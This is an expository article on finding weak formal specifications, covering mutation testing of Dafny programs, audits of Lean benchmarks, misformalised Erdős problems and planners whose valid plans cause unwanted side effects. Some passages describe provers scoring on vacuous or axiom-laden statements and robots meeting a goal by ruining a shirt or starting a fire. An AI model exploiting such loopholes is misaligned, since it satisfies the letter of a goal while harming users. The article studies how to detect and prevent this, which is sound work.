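Testing a specification against known cases depends on somebody thinking of the right ones. Mutation testing generates cases automatically. A tool makes a small change to a working program and uses a verifier to check whether the changed program, called a mutant, still meets the specification. If it does, either the change didn't affect what the program does or the specification allows something that the original program didn't do. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (Bugrara, 2019) proposed testing smart-contract specifications this way.

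Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) built such a tool for Dafny, described in *MutDafny*. It can make 40 kinds of change, such as replacing a plus with a minus, deleting a statement, swapping two neighbouring lines or using the wrong variable. They adapted 30 of these from tools for other languages and derived the other ten from 1,475 likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects.

They ran it on 794 programs and generated 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of its usable mutants, but 30,459 survived. Of these, 11,035 were in methods that had postconditions. One person spent eight hours examining 284 of them, from 24 randomly chosen files.

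| Result of the inspection | Surviving mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed to a weak specification | 77 | 27% |
| Behaved the same as the original program | 157 | 55% |
| Inconclusive | 50 | 18% |

The 77 useful mutants pointed to five weak specifications. One was for a method that should return the elements common to two arrays. The postcondition required every returned element to be in both arrays, but didn't require the method to return every such element. After the tool deleted one `if` block, the method always returned an empty list and still satisfied the postcondition. Another specification, for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value.

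Finding five weak specifications in 24 files is worrying, although four of the five came from programs that language models had written for an earlier study. The labour is a bigger obstacle. Inspecting all 11,035 surviving mutants at the same pace would take about 310 hours, and more than half of that time would probably go on mutants that behave exactly like the original.

*DafnyCert*, published in November 2026, removes most of this labour. It reports a specification as weak only if it finds a mutant that passes and an input on which the mutant's output differs from the original program's. In one example, the program calculates how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step is too large, but the postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a mutant that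 always returns 0 also passes.

To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a method that calls the original method twice with the same input, then has Dafny try to prove from the specification alone that the two results are equal. If Dafny succeeds, any two programs that satisfy the specification must return the same result for the same input.

The tool found weak specifications in 3,323 of 3,910 methods from two collections, and strong ones in the other 587. This rate isn't typical, because a language model had been asked to write one weak and one strong specification for each problem in the larger collection. The errors in the labels are more informative. Among that collection's files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People had labelled the smaller collection by judging whether each specification captured the task. The tool's results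 differed from 20 of their 218 labels, and in 19 of those the annotators had approved a weak specification, which fits readers' tendency to approve what they see.

A weak specification isn't always wrong, though. If a user asks for any free seat on a train, the specification should allow every free seat as a correct answer.

Goldweber and colleagues mutate the specification instead of the program, discarding changes that make it weaker or vacuous. If the program still passes a stricter specification, the original allows behaviour that the program never shows. For example, a sorting specification requires each number to be less than *or equal to* the next. If a tool changes this to "less than", a correct sorting program fails because the input may contain repeats. A program that always returns an empty list still passes, which strongly suggests that something is wrong.

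They tested 14 specifications, six of them from real verified systems, and found ten errors, including at least one in each real system. Mutation led them to two, and the proofs about known cases led them to the three in QBFT. The other five came from a much cruder check of about 300 lines, which doesn't run a prover and only looks at which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention. In a verified encryption library from Amazon Web Services, the postconditions constrained only part of what the Encrypt and Decrypt methods returned, so a version of Encrypt that always returned a single zero byte would have passed verification. It makes sense to run this check first because it takes so little effort.

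Across all 14 specifications, 61 mutants survived, and the researchers judged 13 of them to be false alarms. That is a lower rate of false alarms than Amaral and colleagues got, but many of the specifications contained planted errors. Mutation also missed a planted error. When the researchers paired a faulty sorting specification with a correct program, none of the 50 mutants survived, because the details of the program's proof ruled them out.

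Mutation scores are hard to compare between languages. In *SWE-Proof*, the differences in scores between verification tools reflected the languages more than the quality of the specifications. In the Lean-based tools, almost every operation in a program affects its result, so a mutant is easier to catch.

### An audit of Lean benchmarks

Mathematical statements need somewhat different checks because there is no program to mutate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers for Lean statements and ran them on 13 variants of five problem collections. Their taxonomy has three main categories of fault:

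- Fidelity faults, where the Lean statement doesn't match the problem. It may leave out a condition, mistranslate one, use the wrong definition or number system, or fall into a trap in Lean's arithmetic.
- Evaluation loopholes, where the testing software accepts something that isn't a real proof.
- Maintenance faults, such as changed library definitions, inconsistent copies and source problems that were wrong to begin with.

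Subtraction is one of the arithmetic traps. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. In Problem 5164 of the FormalMath collection, M is the set of all numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The problem's claim is that N contains every member of M and at least one other number. The members of M are 2, 5, 10, 17, ..., but the members of N depend on whether subtraction can give a negative result.

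| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| The same expression in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In ordinary arithmetic, N contains everything in M as well as 1, so the claim is true. In the Lean version, N is missing both 1 and 2, so the claim is false, and M contains all of N and more. The formula looks just like the textbook's, so a reader would probably approve it. A checker can flag the problem by looking for subtractions and trying to prove that the result never goes below zero. Similar checkers look for division by zero, which Lean's library defines as 0.

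The audit covered about 10,000 problems and produced 4,833 findings. A finding is a warning, some warnings are false alarms, and one problem can trigger several, so the total doesn't mean that nearly half the problems are wrong. The variants also overlap, since seven of the 13 are versions of a single collection, miniF2F, and two of those seven contain the same statements divided up differently.

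The 398 findings with a machine-checked certificate are much stronger evidence, because a program established that each statement had a serious fault, such as being false or vacuous. But half of them involve a single kind of fault in one collection, ProverBench. Its files declared statements as axioms, so a prover could cite them instead of proving them.

These faults affect the scores of AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 certified problems and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores by making problems easier.

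The checkers are poor at finding omissions. One competition problem is to prove an inequality and determine when the two sides are equal. Some Lean versions omit the second part, but the remaining statement is true and well formed, so these checkers have nothing to flag. The researchers therefore tried language models on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

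### A precise statement of the wrong wish

Suppose a shop owner wants products listed with the highest price first, and a developer writes the repaired sorting specification, which puts the lowest first. The specification is consistent, because every list of prices has a sorted version. It is also realisable and not vacuous, and it is strong because each input has exactly one acceptable output. The verifier will reject every mutant that changes the output. The known cases will pass too if the same developer writes them, since that developer will expect 1, 3, 3 from the input 3, 1, 3.

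*DafnyCert* acknowledges that a strong specification may describe the wrong behaviour exactly. Kress-Gazit and Torfah likewise observe that nobody can define completeness formally, because it depends on what the user wants. The checks can show that a goal is empty, contradictory or loose, but somebody has to ask the shop to find out that this one is backwards.

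## Using a theorem prover to find errors in a statement

Mathematicians who write an open problem in Lean can have an AI prover try both to prove and to refute the statement. If the prover settles a well-known problem almost at once, the statement may contain a mistake. The prover can't detect such a mistake, because it works only on the formula. But its proof has to use whatever makes the statement easy, so a person who reads the proof can often find the mistake there.

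*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of mathematical problems in Lean, gives an example from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. Suppose A and B are sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. Green asked whether adding every member of A to every member of B must give at least one composite number, meaning a product of two smaller numbers. An early Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. A prover can refute it with N = 1, because both sets are then {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green meant large N but hadn't spelled that out, and the corrected version includes this condition.

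That statement was too strong, so it was false. When a statement is too weak, the warning sign is a proof that is too easy. The collection once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which every coefficient is odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, so the coefficients of x² + 3x + 1 are 1, 3, 1, followed by infinitely many zeros. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

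### The Formal Conjectures project

The collection, which Google DeepMind runs with outside contributors, has 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are solved problems, fewer than half of which have a known formal proof. Most of the rest are small tests of definitions. For example, a test for a definition of "prime" might prove that 7 is prime and that 1 isn't. If a definition is wrong, an easy test is likely to fail, and that failure is much simpler to diagnose than strange behaviour in a hard conjecture.

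People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, also attempts new statements before they enter the collection, and automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the existing ones. When the maintainers inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements rather than new mathematics.

The project has so far corrected 291 misformalisations, formal statements that don't match what the mathematician meant. It sorts them by where the error began. In a translation-level error, the source was clear but the person writing the Lean mistranslated it. In an underspecified-source error, the source is correct but leaves something out. In a source-level error, the original text doesn't match what its author intended.

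| Level | Type of error | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a dropped condition | 140 | 48% |
| Translation | Semantic, such as overlooking how Lean defines a number or operation | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Syntactic, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
| Underspecified | An unwritten convention | 23 | 8% |
| Source | A change as the problem was repeated in print | 15 | 5% |
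| Source | A mathematical mistake in the original | 1 | 0.3% |

The polynomial definition was a semantic error. One of the misrepresentations was in Erdős Problem 944, which is whether a certain kind of graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) exists. The solver can choose how many points to use. The Lean version fixed the points first, so it required such a graph on every set of points, including a set with only one. No one-point graph qualifies, because the graph must need at least four colours to give joined points different colours, and a single point needs only one.

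Translation errors make up 87% of the total, which is fairly encouraging because a reviewer can find them by comparing the Lean with the source. But the table counts only errors that somebody noticed, and errors in the source are harder to notice. *Formal Conjectures* also doesn't break the errors down by how they were found, so we don't know how many of the 291 the provers found.

Errors at the other two levels can lead to better mathematics. The original question in Erdős Problem 978 was whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values f(n) that are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. Several attempts to write this in Lean showed that it needed more conditions, including that no prime raised to that power divides *every* value of f.

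The polynomial f(n) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) + 8 shows why. It has degree 5, so the question is whether infinitely many of its values are not divisible by any cube greater than 1. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so 2³ divides every value and the answer is trivially no. The revised English wording excludes such polynomials.

AlphaProof helped expose an error in a source for Problem 918. The problem asks for a huge infinite graph in which every part of a certain smaller infinite size can be coloured with ℵ₀ colours, where ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number. A 1968 paper by Erdős and Hajnal says "at most ℵ₀", but a 1969 paper by Erdős leaves out "at most". A draft in Lean required each of these parts to need exactly ℵ₀ colours, which is a very different question because a part with no lines needs only one. Visitors to the Erdős problems website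 found a trivial solution to one reading of the wording without "at most", AlphaProof found one to another, and the Lean version now says "at most".

### Errors that leave a problem hard

A prover exposes a mistake only if the mistake makes the statement easy to prove or refute. The project has some evidence of what this misses. It picked 100 statements at random from everything except the open problems, froze them as a benchmark, and later audited all 100 by hand and with language models. At least 14 didn't match their sources:

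- Seven had slightly different meanings but were at least as hard as the intended problems.
- Four were impossible to prove as written.
- Three were weaker than intended.

AlphaProof attempted the 100 statements ten times at each of two search budgets and disproved none of them, so it did not flag the four unprovable statements. This result probably makes the method look worse than it is, since earlier runs had presumably caught the errors that AlphaProof finds easily. The seven slightly altered statements are a more basic problem, because a prover that fails on one of them gives the same result as if it had failed on the correct version.

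The rate could well be higher among open problems, because they have no known solution to check the statement against. When a problem has a known solution, somebody can eventually turn that solution into a Lean proof and discover that it doesn't fit the statement.

### Problem 124 and its missing condition

In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős Problem 124 within hours. The problem starts with a list of bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 add up to exactly 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of one number for each base, where each number's digits in its base are all 0 or 1.

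There are two versions of this problem. In the harder one, which Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li published in 1996, every number in the sum must end in at least one 0. With bases 3, 4 and 7, this restriction makes it impossible to make 17, which is easy to make otherwise because it is 101 in base 4. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common divisor above 1, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that divisor. When Erdős repeated the problem in two collections in 1997, he left out the restriction on the last digits.

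Aristotle proved the 1997 version. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the problem's page in the collection, now states the two versions separately and credits Aristotle with proving only the 1997 version.

Two accounts of the result seem to conflict because they describe different versions of the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis from his English statement, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. *Formal Conjectures* says that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, which didn't matter because Aristotle's proof didn't use it. A perfect translation of Erdős's 1997 text into Lean would have preserved the omission.

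Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) shows how quickly experts can sort out such a case. About 40 minutes after the first message, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked for someone who knew the problem to check the statement. Within about three hours of the first message, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, had explained that the proof was correct but appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997, but called this pure speculation.

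Nobody seems to have noticed the easy solution for 28 years, but mathematicians may not have looked for it. Bloom had only copied the problem onto the website, and he doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. The prover's main advantage here may have been that it tried a neglected problem.

### When a quick proof stops being suspicious

Problem 728 was easy for a different reason. The task was to find, for given positive constants ε and C, whole numbers a, b and n such that a > εn, b > εn, a + b > n + C log n, and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. (The factorial n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.) If ε is less than 1, a solver can choose a large n and set a = b = n. Both products are then n! × n!, so the first divides the second.

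The corrected version assumes that ε is small and caps a + b at n + C′ log n, where C′ is any constant greater than C. Erdős died in 1996, so others had to decide that this was the interesting question. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom often had to work out the most sensible version of a problem that Erdős had stated unclearly.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together solved Erdős Problem 728 by proving a result about a gap of logarithmic size. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes this as the first solution to an Erdős problem that people regard as fully autonomous work by AI. That judgment depends on people agreeing about what the problem was.

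As provers improve, a quick proof becomes weaker evidence that a statement contains an error. Of 100 open problems that *Formal Conjectures* froze as a benchmark, 17 have since been counted as solved, 13 of them with a formal proof. A maintainer who gets a proof overnight can no longer assume that the problem was misstated, so the project has someone inspect the statement whenever a prover settles an open problem.

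A proof that exploits a loophole in a statement is worth keeping as a test. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a collection of small proofs showing why certain formulations are unsuitable. Each proof should stop compiling when somebody fixes the statement it exposes, so if it still compiles after a repair, the repair probably didn't work.

### Reading 24 lines instead of 17 million

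The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best case so far for writing a goal formally. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a person has to read 19 lines of statements and a short list of axioms, 24 lines in all. The statements cover five theorems, including the hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions.

The hypothesis takes up two of those lines. In words, if s is a complex number at which the zeta function ζ equals 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader can test each condition by removing it. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 isn't 1/2.

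The statement makes an exception for 1 because a Lean function must have a value everywhere. Mathematicians leave ζ undefined at 1, but the library's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. If it had given 0, the statement would have been false without the exception. The first version that David Loeffler announced lacked the exception, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Since −0.977 isn't 0, the two versions are equivalent, so trying to prove the statement would not have revealed the omission.

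The symbol ζ also has to mean the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the definition and Lean proofs of well-known facts about it, such as ζ(2) = π²/6. These facts test the definition, like the small tests in Formal Conjectures, because a wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy them all. The paper came out 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

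Reviewers also have to rule out extra axioms, like the ones in ProverBench's files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The 8,322 library files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a hidden change to the definitions.

The Lean community reports that volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only the standard library. Jason Rute had recommended such files in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) because they give everyone a clear target. The library's version also matters. A shorter proof of about 76,000 lines uses a version in which some lower-level definitions have changed. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody had formally checked whether the two statements are equivalent, even though they look the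 same.

Most theorems are harder to inspect. A post on Buzzard's blog, Xena, describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To judge the statement, a reader would need to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. According to the post, nobody is known to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and the strongest evidence for the statement is that it has been proved.

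That is reasonable evidence that the definitions don't leave a real group off the list, because an omission would make the claim that the list is complete false, and so impossible to prove. But if a definition were too broad, the list would cover more than it should, which would only make the claim easier to prove.

### Statements written before the answer

A counterexample needs a correct statement just as much as a proof does, because leaving out a condition can make a true conjecture false. In 2026, Levent Alpöge used the AI model Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. *Formal Conjectures* already included a Lean statement of the conjecture, and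 a formal proof confirmed that the counterexample refutes that statement.

People used the collection in the same way for a solution to the Hopf problem in geometry. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time also used the collection's statement, changing only details such as names and imports. Someone who already has an answer may be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to choose a formulation that fits it. Using a statement that others published earlier removes that temptation, though they may still have made a mistake.

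### Goals outside mathematics

Catching errors this way depends largely on conditions that ordinary goals don't meet. Mathematicians were suspicious of the quick solution to Problem 124 because they expected an open problem to be hard. A user expects putting block A on block B to be easy, so a one-move plan looks like success even if the user forgot to mention block C.

A reviewer can still use a prover on such a goal to check whether the goal has a particular consequence. For the three blocks, the reviewer could have the prover try to prove that C is alone on the table whenever On(A, B) holds. The prover would refute this with a counterexample in which all three blocks are stacked in a tower. This works even for goals with far too many possible outcomes to list, but, as with known cases, the reviewer has to think of checking C.

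Mathematics also has the advantage of shared definitions. Many people use the library's zeta function and have proved facts about it, so they have had many chances to notice a mistake in its definition. A warehouse's definition of "delivered" may have one author and no established facts to test it against. Whether *delivered* is true may also depend on a sensor.

Mistakes also have different consequences. When Aristotle proved the easier version of Problem 124, the main risk was misleading publicity, and Bloom cleared up the confusion within hours. A robot that finds an equally unexpected way to satisfy its goal may act before anyone checks its plan. Engineers can avoid some of this risk by first having the planner search without acting, so that someone can examine an odd plan before a machine carries it out.

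## Comparing a planner's plan with what the user expected

A plan can be valid and optimal and still do something the user would have forbidden, because a PDDL goal constrains only the facts it names. Classical planning assumes that every fact stays the same unless an action changes it (the frame assumption). This assumption describes only what actions do, so it doesn't lead the planner to choose actions that change little.

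### A dry floor and a dirty shirt

A household robot has the goal *floor-dry*. At the start, there is water on the kitchen floor, the user's only clean shirt is on a chair, and the mop is in its cupboard. The robot has four actions.

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe with shirt | *shirt-clean* | *floor-dry* | *shirt-clean* | 1 |
| Fetch mop | *mop-stored* | *holding-mop* | *mop-stored* | 2 |
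| Mop floor | *holding-mop* | *floor-dry* | nothing | 1 |
| Store mop | *holding-mop* | *mop-stored* | *holding-mop* | 2 |

Three plans are worth comparing.

| Plan | Cost | Facts changed, apart from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe with shirt | 1 | *shirt-clean* |
| Fetch mop, mop floor | 3 | *mop-stored*, *holding-mop* |
| Fetch mop, mop floor, store mop | 5 | none |

The first plan leaves the user with no clean shirt for a job interview in an hour. Adding *shirt-clean* to the goal fixes this, but the optimal plan then ends with the robot standing in the kitchen with the mop. The planner returns the plan most people would have meant from the start only once the goal also includes *mop-stored*.

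*Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a more dangerous example. A user asks a robot to water some greenhouse plants and expects it to use a pail. The optimal plan uses a hose. Water from the hose splashes the heat lamps, which shatter and start a fire. The user didn't know that the robot could use hoses.

Users can also write down what must never happen. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, 2022) studies conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. This is stricter than adding a fact to the goal, because a robot that dirtied a shirt and then washed it would still satisfy the goal *shirt-clean*. But the user still has to think of each condition to avoid.

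### Planning so that others can still reach their goals

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), look for protection that doesn't depend on listing every fact that matters. They define three kinds of side effect:

- A fluent side effect is a change to a fact that the goal didn't ask for. ("Fluent" is another word for a fact that can change.)
- A goal side effect puts a goal out of reach for someone who could have achieved it before the plan ran.
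- A policy side effect stops someone's particular way of reaching a goal from working, though another way may remain.

To minimise changed facts, they alter the planning problem and give it to an ordinary planner that looks for the lowest-cost plan. Ordinary actions cost 0 in this version. Once the plan has reached its goal, a new action called *end* blocks them, and the planner must then record whether each fact outside the goal changed. Recording a changed fact costs 1, and recording an unchanged one costs 0. In the kitchen, wiping with the shirt costs 1, leaving the mop out costs 2 and putting it away costs 0, so the planner puts the mop away.

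But if the robot had no action for storing the mop, the same method would choose the shirt plan, because it changes one fact and the mop plan changes two. The method counts a misplaced mop and a ruined shirt equally unless somebody weights them differently.

Protecting others' goals requires a larger change to the planning problem. Once the robot has reached its goal, a new action saves a copy of the state. The planner then tries to reach each of the other goals in turn, using the actions of the person or machine that might have that goal, and restores the saved state between attempts. Giving up on a goal adds a penalty equal to the weight the designer gave it. The solution with the lowest total penalty therefore begins with a plan for the robot that keeps the greatest total weight of the others' goals achievable.

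Klassen and colleagues tested this on 12 problems. The table shows total results for ten of them, since the other two repeat one of the ten with irrelevant objects added. Dashes mark results the paper doesn't report.

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Others' plans broken (of 52) | Others' goals out of reach (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan cost | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
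| Broken plans | – | 11 | – |
| Lost goals | – | – | 1 |

Changing fewer facts was a poor substitute for protecting goals. In one problem, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter those squares. The ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three of the animals' goals. The plan with the fewest changes changed 13 facts and still blocked all three goals. A plan meant to protect goals used the truck's limited ability to clean up oil and blocked only one. In another problem, the ordinary plan blocked no goals, but the plan with the fewest changes blocked one.

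Protecting goals took the planner between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. These are small problems, so the time could become a serious obstacle on large ones.

The greater difficulty is that the designer must list in advance the goals to protect, who might pursue them and what actions those people can take. A designer who thinks to list "user dressed for the interview" could have added *shirt-clean* to the robot's goal instead. The list is still useful because it can serve every chore in the house, whereas a repaired goal serves only one. But a plan that protects the listed goals may damage others. The basic definition also ignores effort. If the user could wash the shirt and still be dressed for the interview, that goal would remain reachable and the method would count no harm, even if washing and drying took three hours.

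*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that doesn't need the list. It rewards a learning agent for staying able to reach any possible state. That reward alone would give the agent a reason to take food away from someone who is eating it, since eating the food rules out future tasks that involve it. The method removes this incentive by ignoring tasks that would also have become impossible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. Klassen and colleagues don't face the problem because they assume that nobody else acts until the robot has finished, which is rarely true in a kitchen.

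### Goals based on a wrong idea of the machine

People leave things out partly because they misjudge what a machine can do. *PerceptTwin (2026)* gives the example of a robot with one arm, which must open a fridge before picking something up, while most people could pick the thing up first.

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) defines a wrong goal in a way that covers this kind of mistake. Gᴴ is the written goal, and G\* is the full goal the user had in mind. Gᴴ is misaligned if the machine has some sequence of actions that ends in a state where all of Gᴴ is true but part of G\* is not. In the kitchen example, Gᴴ is *floor-dry*, and G\* also includes *shirt-clean* and *mop-stored*. Gᴴ is misaligned because the machine can dry the floor by wiping it with the shirt, which makes *shirt-clean* false.

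The definition covers even sequences that a sensible planner would never choose. By this standard, the goal of putting block A on B is misaligned even when the shortest plan happens to leave block C where the user wanted it. This strictness seems right because a change in action costs could make the planner choose a different plan.

Their main example is a user who asks a robot for tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard, so the cheapest plan uses those. The user also supplies a plan, which is to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but the plan is still a clue to what the user wants. The procedure has four steps:

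1. Run the user's plan in a model of what the user believes about the robot. The final state contains everything the user could want, along with accidental facts such as the ladder's position.
2. If the robot can make every fact in that state true, do so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, ask about the facts one at a time, such as whether the ladder has to be used. Facts that would explain why the user's plan is longer than necessary count as more likely goals. Someone who would accept any tea would hardly bother with a ladder.
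4. Stop when there is a plan that achieves everything the user has confirmed and everything still unasked, or when the confirmed facts are impossible to achieve together.

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking users "Is that all you want?" would not work, because people don't mention things they can't imagine being otherwise. Someone asking for tea wouldn't specify that it should contain water, but could answer a direct question about it.

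The procedure was tested on 25 standard planning problems, with one fact deleted from each goal and the model of the user's beliefs altered. In 13 problems the robot didn't need to ask any questions. In the other 12 it asked about roughly 63% of the facts it could have asked about. One problem took 29 questions on average, which is more than most people would answer to get an errand done. A program with access to the true goal answered the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well real users would cope.

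The procedure also needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs. But *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a set of possible models. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum and expects to cross the river and see the city centre on the way. The tourist doesn't mention either because they don't know about the metro and think every route includes both. For each possible user model, the method finds the places that every route passes through, then asks the user about those that the machine's route might miss. In three of the four kinds of 8×8 grid tested, it asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when asking about every such place.

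Language models could in principle guess what a user left out. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave several models a planning problem, an incomplete goal, the user's mistaken belief about the starting state, and the plan the user expected. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest, named exactly the missing facts in 15% to 56% of problems, depending on the problem type. None of the models asked a question until the researchers told them to.

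Having the model ask the user questions helped in some cases. With otherwise identical wording, Gemma-4-26B named the whole goal in 42% of block problems, up from 13% without questions. But on planetary rover problems, Qwen's success rate fell from 52% to 37%. After asking questions, Qwen added facts the user didn't want in 36% of its answers, up from 11%, even though the simulated user, another language model, knew the true goal and often listed it. These models are fairly small and stronger ones may do better, but a reviewer should check any facts a model adds as carefully as the original goal.

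### When no reward is correct

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, extend the idea to rewards, which give an agent points for its actions. They show that when a user has false beliefs, there may be no reward that is both correct and acceptable to that user. For example, a supervisor wants an agent to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches. The supervisor thinks the left switch leads to safety, but it leads to danger, and the right one leads to safety. A reward for pressing the left switch would put the agent in danger. A reward for pressing the right switch would work, but the supervisor would reject it as dangerous.

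This example depends on the fact that the reward is for pressing a switch. In the paper's setting, rewards attach to actions, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state. A reward for *arriving* in the safe state would be correct whichever switch leads there, and so would the planning goal *safe*. Explicit goals therefore have an advantage here, provided that whoever writes the goal describes an outcome rather than a way of reaching it.

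*Distill (2026)* helps users distinguish the actions they care about from those that matter only for their results. It takes a sequence of steps from the user and asks which kind each one is. For example, if the user only cares that the doctor gets the ibuprofen, the robot can ask a nurse to deliver it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that a machine should try to satisfy the user's expectations, meaning the states the user wants it to visit or avoid, because these still apply when the user is wrong about how the machine works. Their algorithm first works out how the written reward would make the machine behave if the user's beliefs were true. It treats states the machine would always visit as possible goals and those it would never visit as possibly forbidden. It then searches for behaviour in the real environment that reaches the possible goals and avoids the possibly forbidden states.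 If there isn't any, it asks the user whether a particular state matters and searches again.

In five kinds of grid world, the new algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the grid, and violated none of the user's expectations. The design of the experiment guaranteed that it would violate none, because the algorithm had a correct model of the user's beliefs and a program answered every question truthfully. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as a clue to the intended one, asked no questions and violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations.

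### What validators and explanations add

A plan validator such as VAL goes through a plan one action at a time. It checks that each action's preconditions hold, updates the facts, and checks the goal at the end. The shirt plan passes, because the only precondition is a clean shirt and the floor ends up dry. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots (2026)* likewise separates checking that a robot can carry out a plan from checking that the goal is clear and suitable.

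A user can learn more from a validator by writing down the plan they expect. Sikes and Sreedharan used VAL to find plans that were valid in the user's model but not in the machine's. The tea drinker's plan would fail at the ladder, so the user would learn what they got wrong about the robot. A pass is less informative, because the mop plan is valid but the robot still uses the shirt, since the plan with the shirt scores better.

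Explanations can close that gap. Model reconciliation, a method Tulli and colleagues trace to 2017 work by Chakraborti and colleagues, explains a surprising plan by telling the user where their model of the machine differs from the real one. In the kitchen, a user who thinks the robot can't clean with clothes expects it to use the mop. A suitable explanation is that the robot can wipe the floor with a shirt at a cost of 1. Once the user knows this, the shirt plan has the lowest cost in their model too.

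That one sentence identifies exactly what the user overlooked, and it is much faster to read than the domain file. But it explains why the plan suits the goal as written, so the user still has to notice that the goal is wrong. If the user knew the robot could use the shirt but didn't think of it, the two models already agree, so there is nothing to reconcile.

### Whether people notice

Recent user studies suggest that people like to see plans. In *SHRIMP (2026)*, participants gave a robot household tasks such as setting a table. They rated the system as significantly more transparent when it showed them the steps and let them edit the plan. Nineteen participants said that seeing the steps helped them understand the plan, and some used the steps to work out how it differed from what they had meant. This is encouraging, but preferring a format may not make people more accurate. In the tests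 of temporal logic, people preferred one format but were no more accurate with it.

People can also infer a goal from part of a plan. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans (2025)*, participants imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse and had to work out which of three goals it was pursuing. The order in which they heard the steps made a large difference. To work as well as an order chosen to be informative, one alternative had to include half the plan and another almost all of it. A reviewer has a harder task because they have no list of possible goals that includes the condition they forgot.

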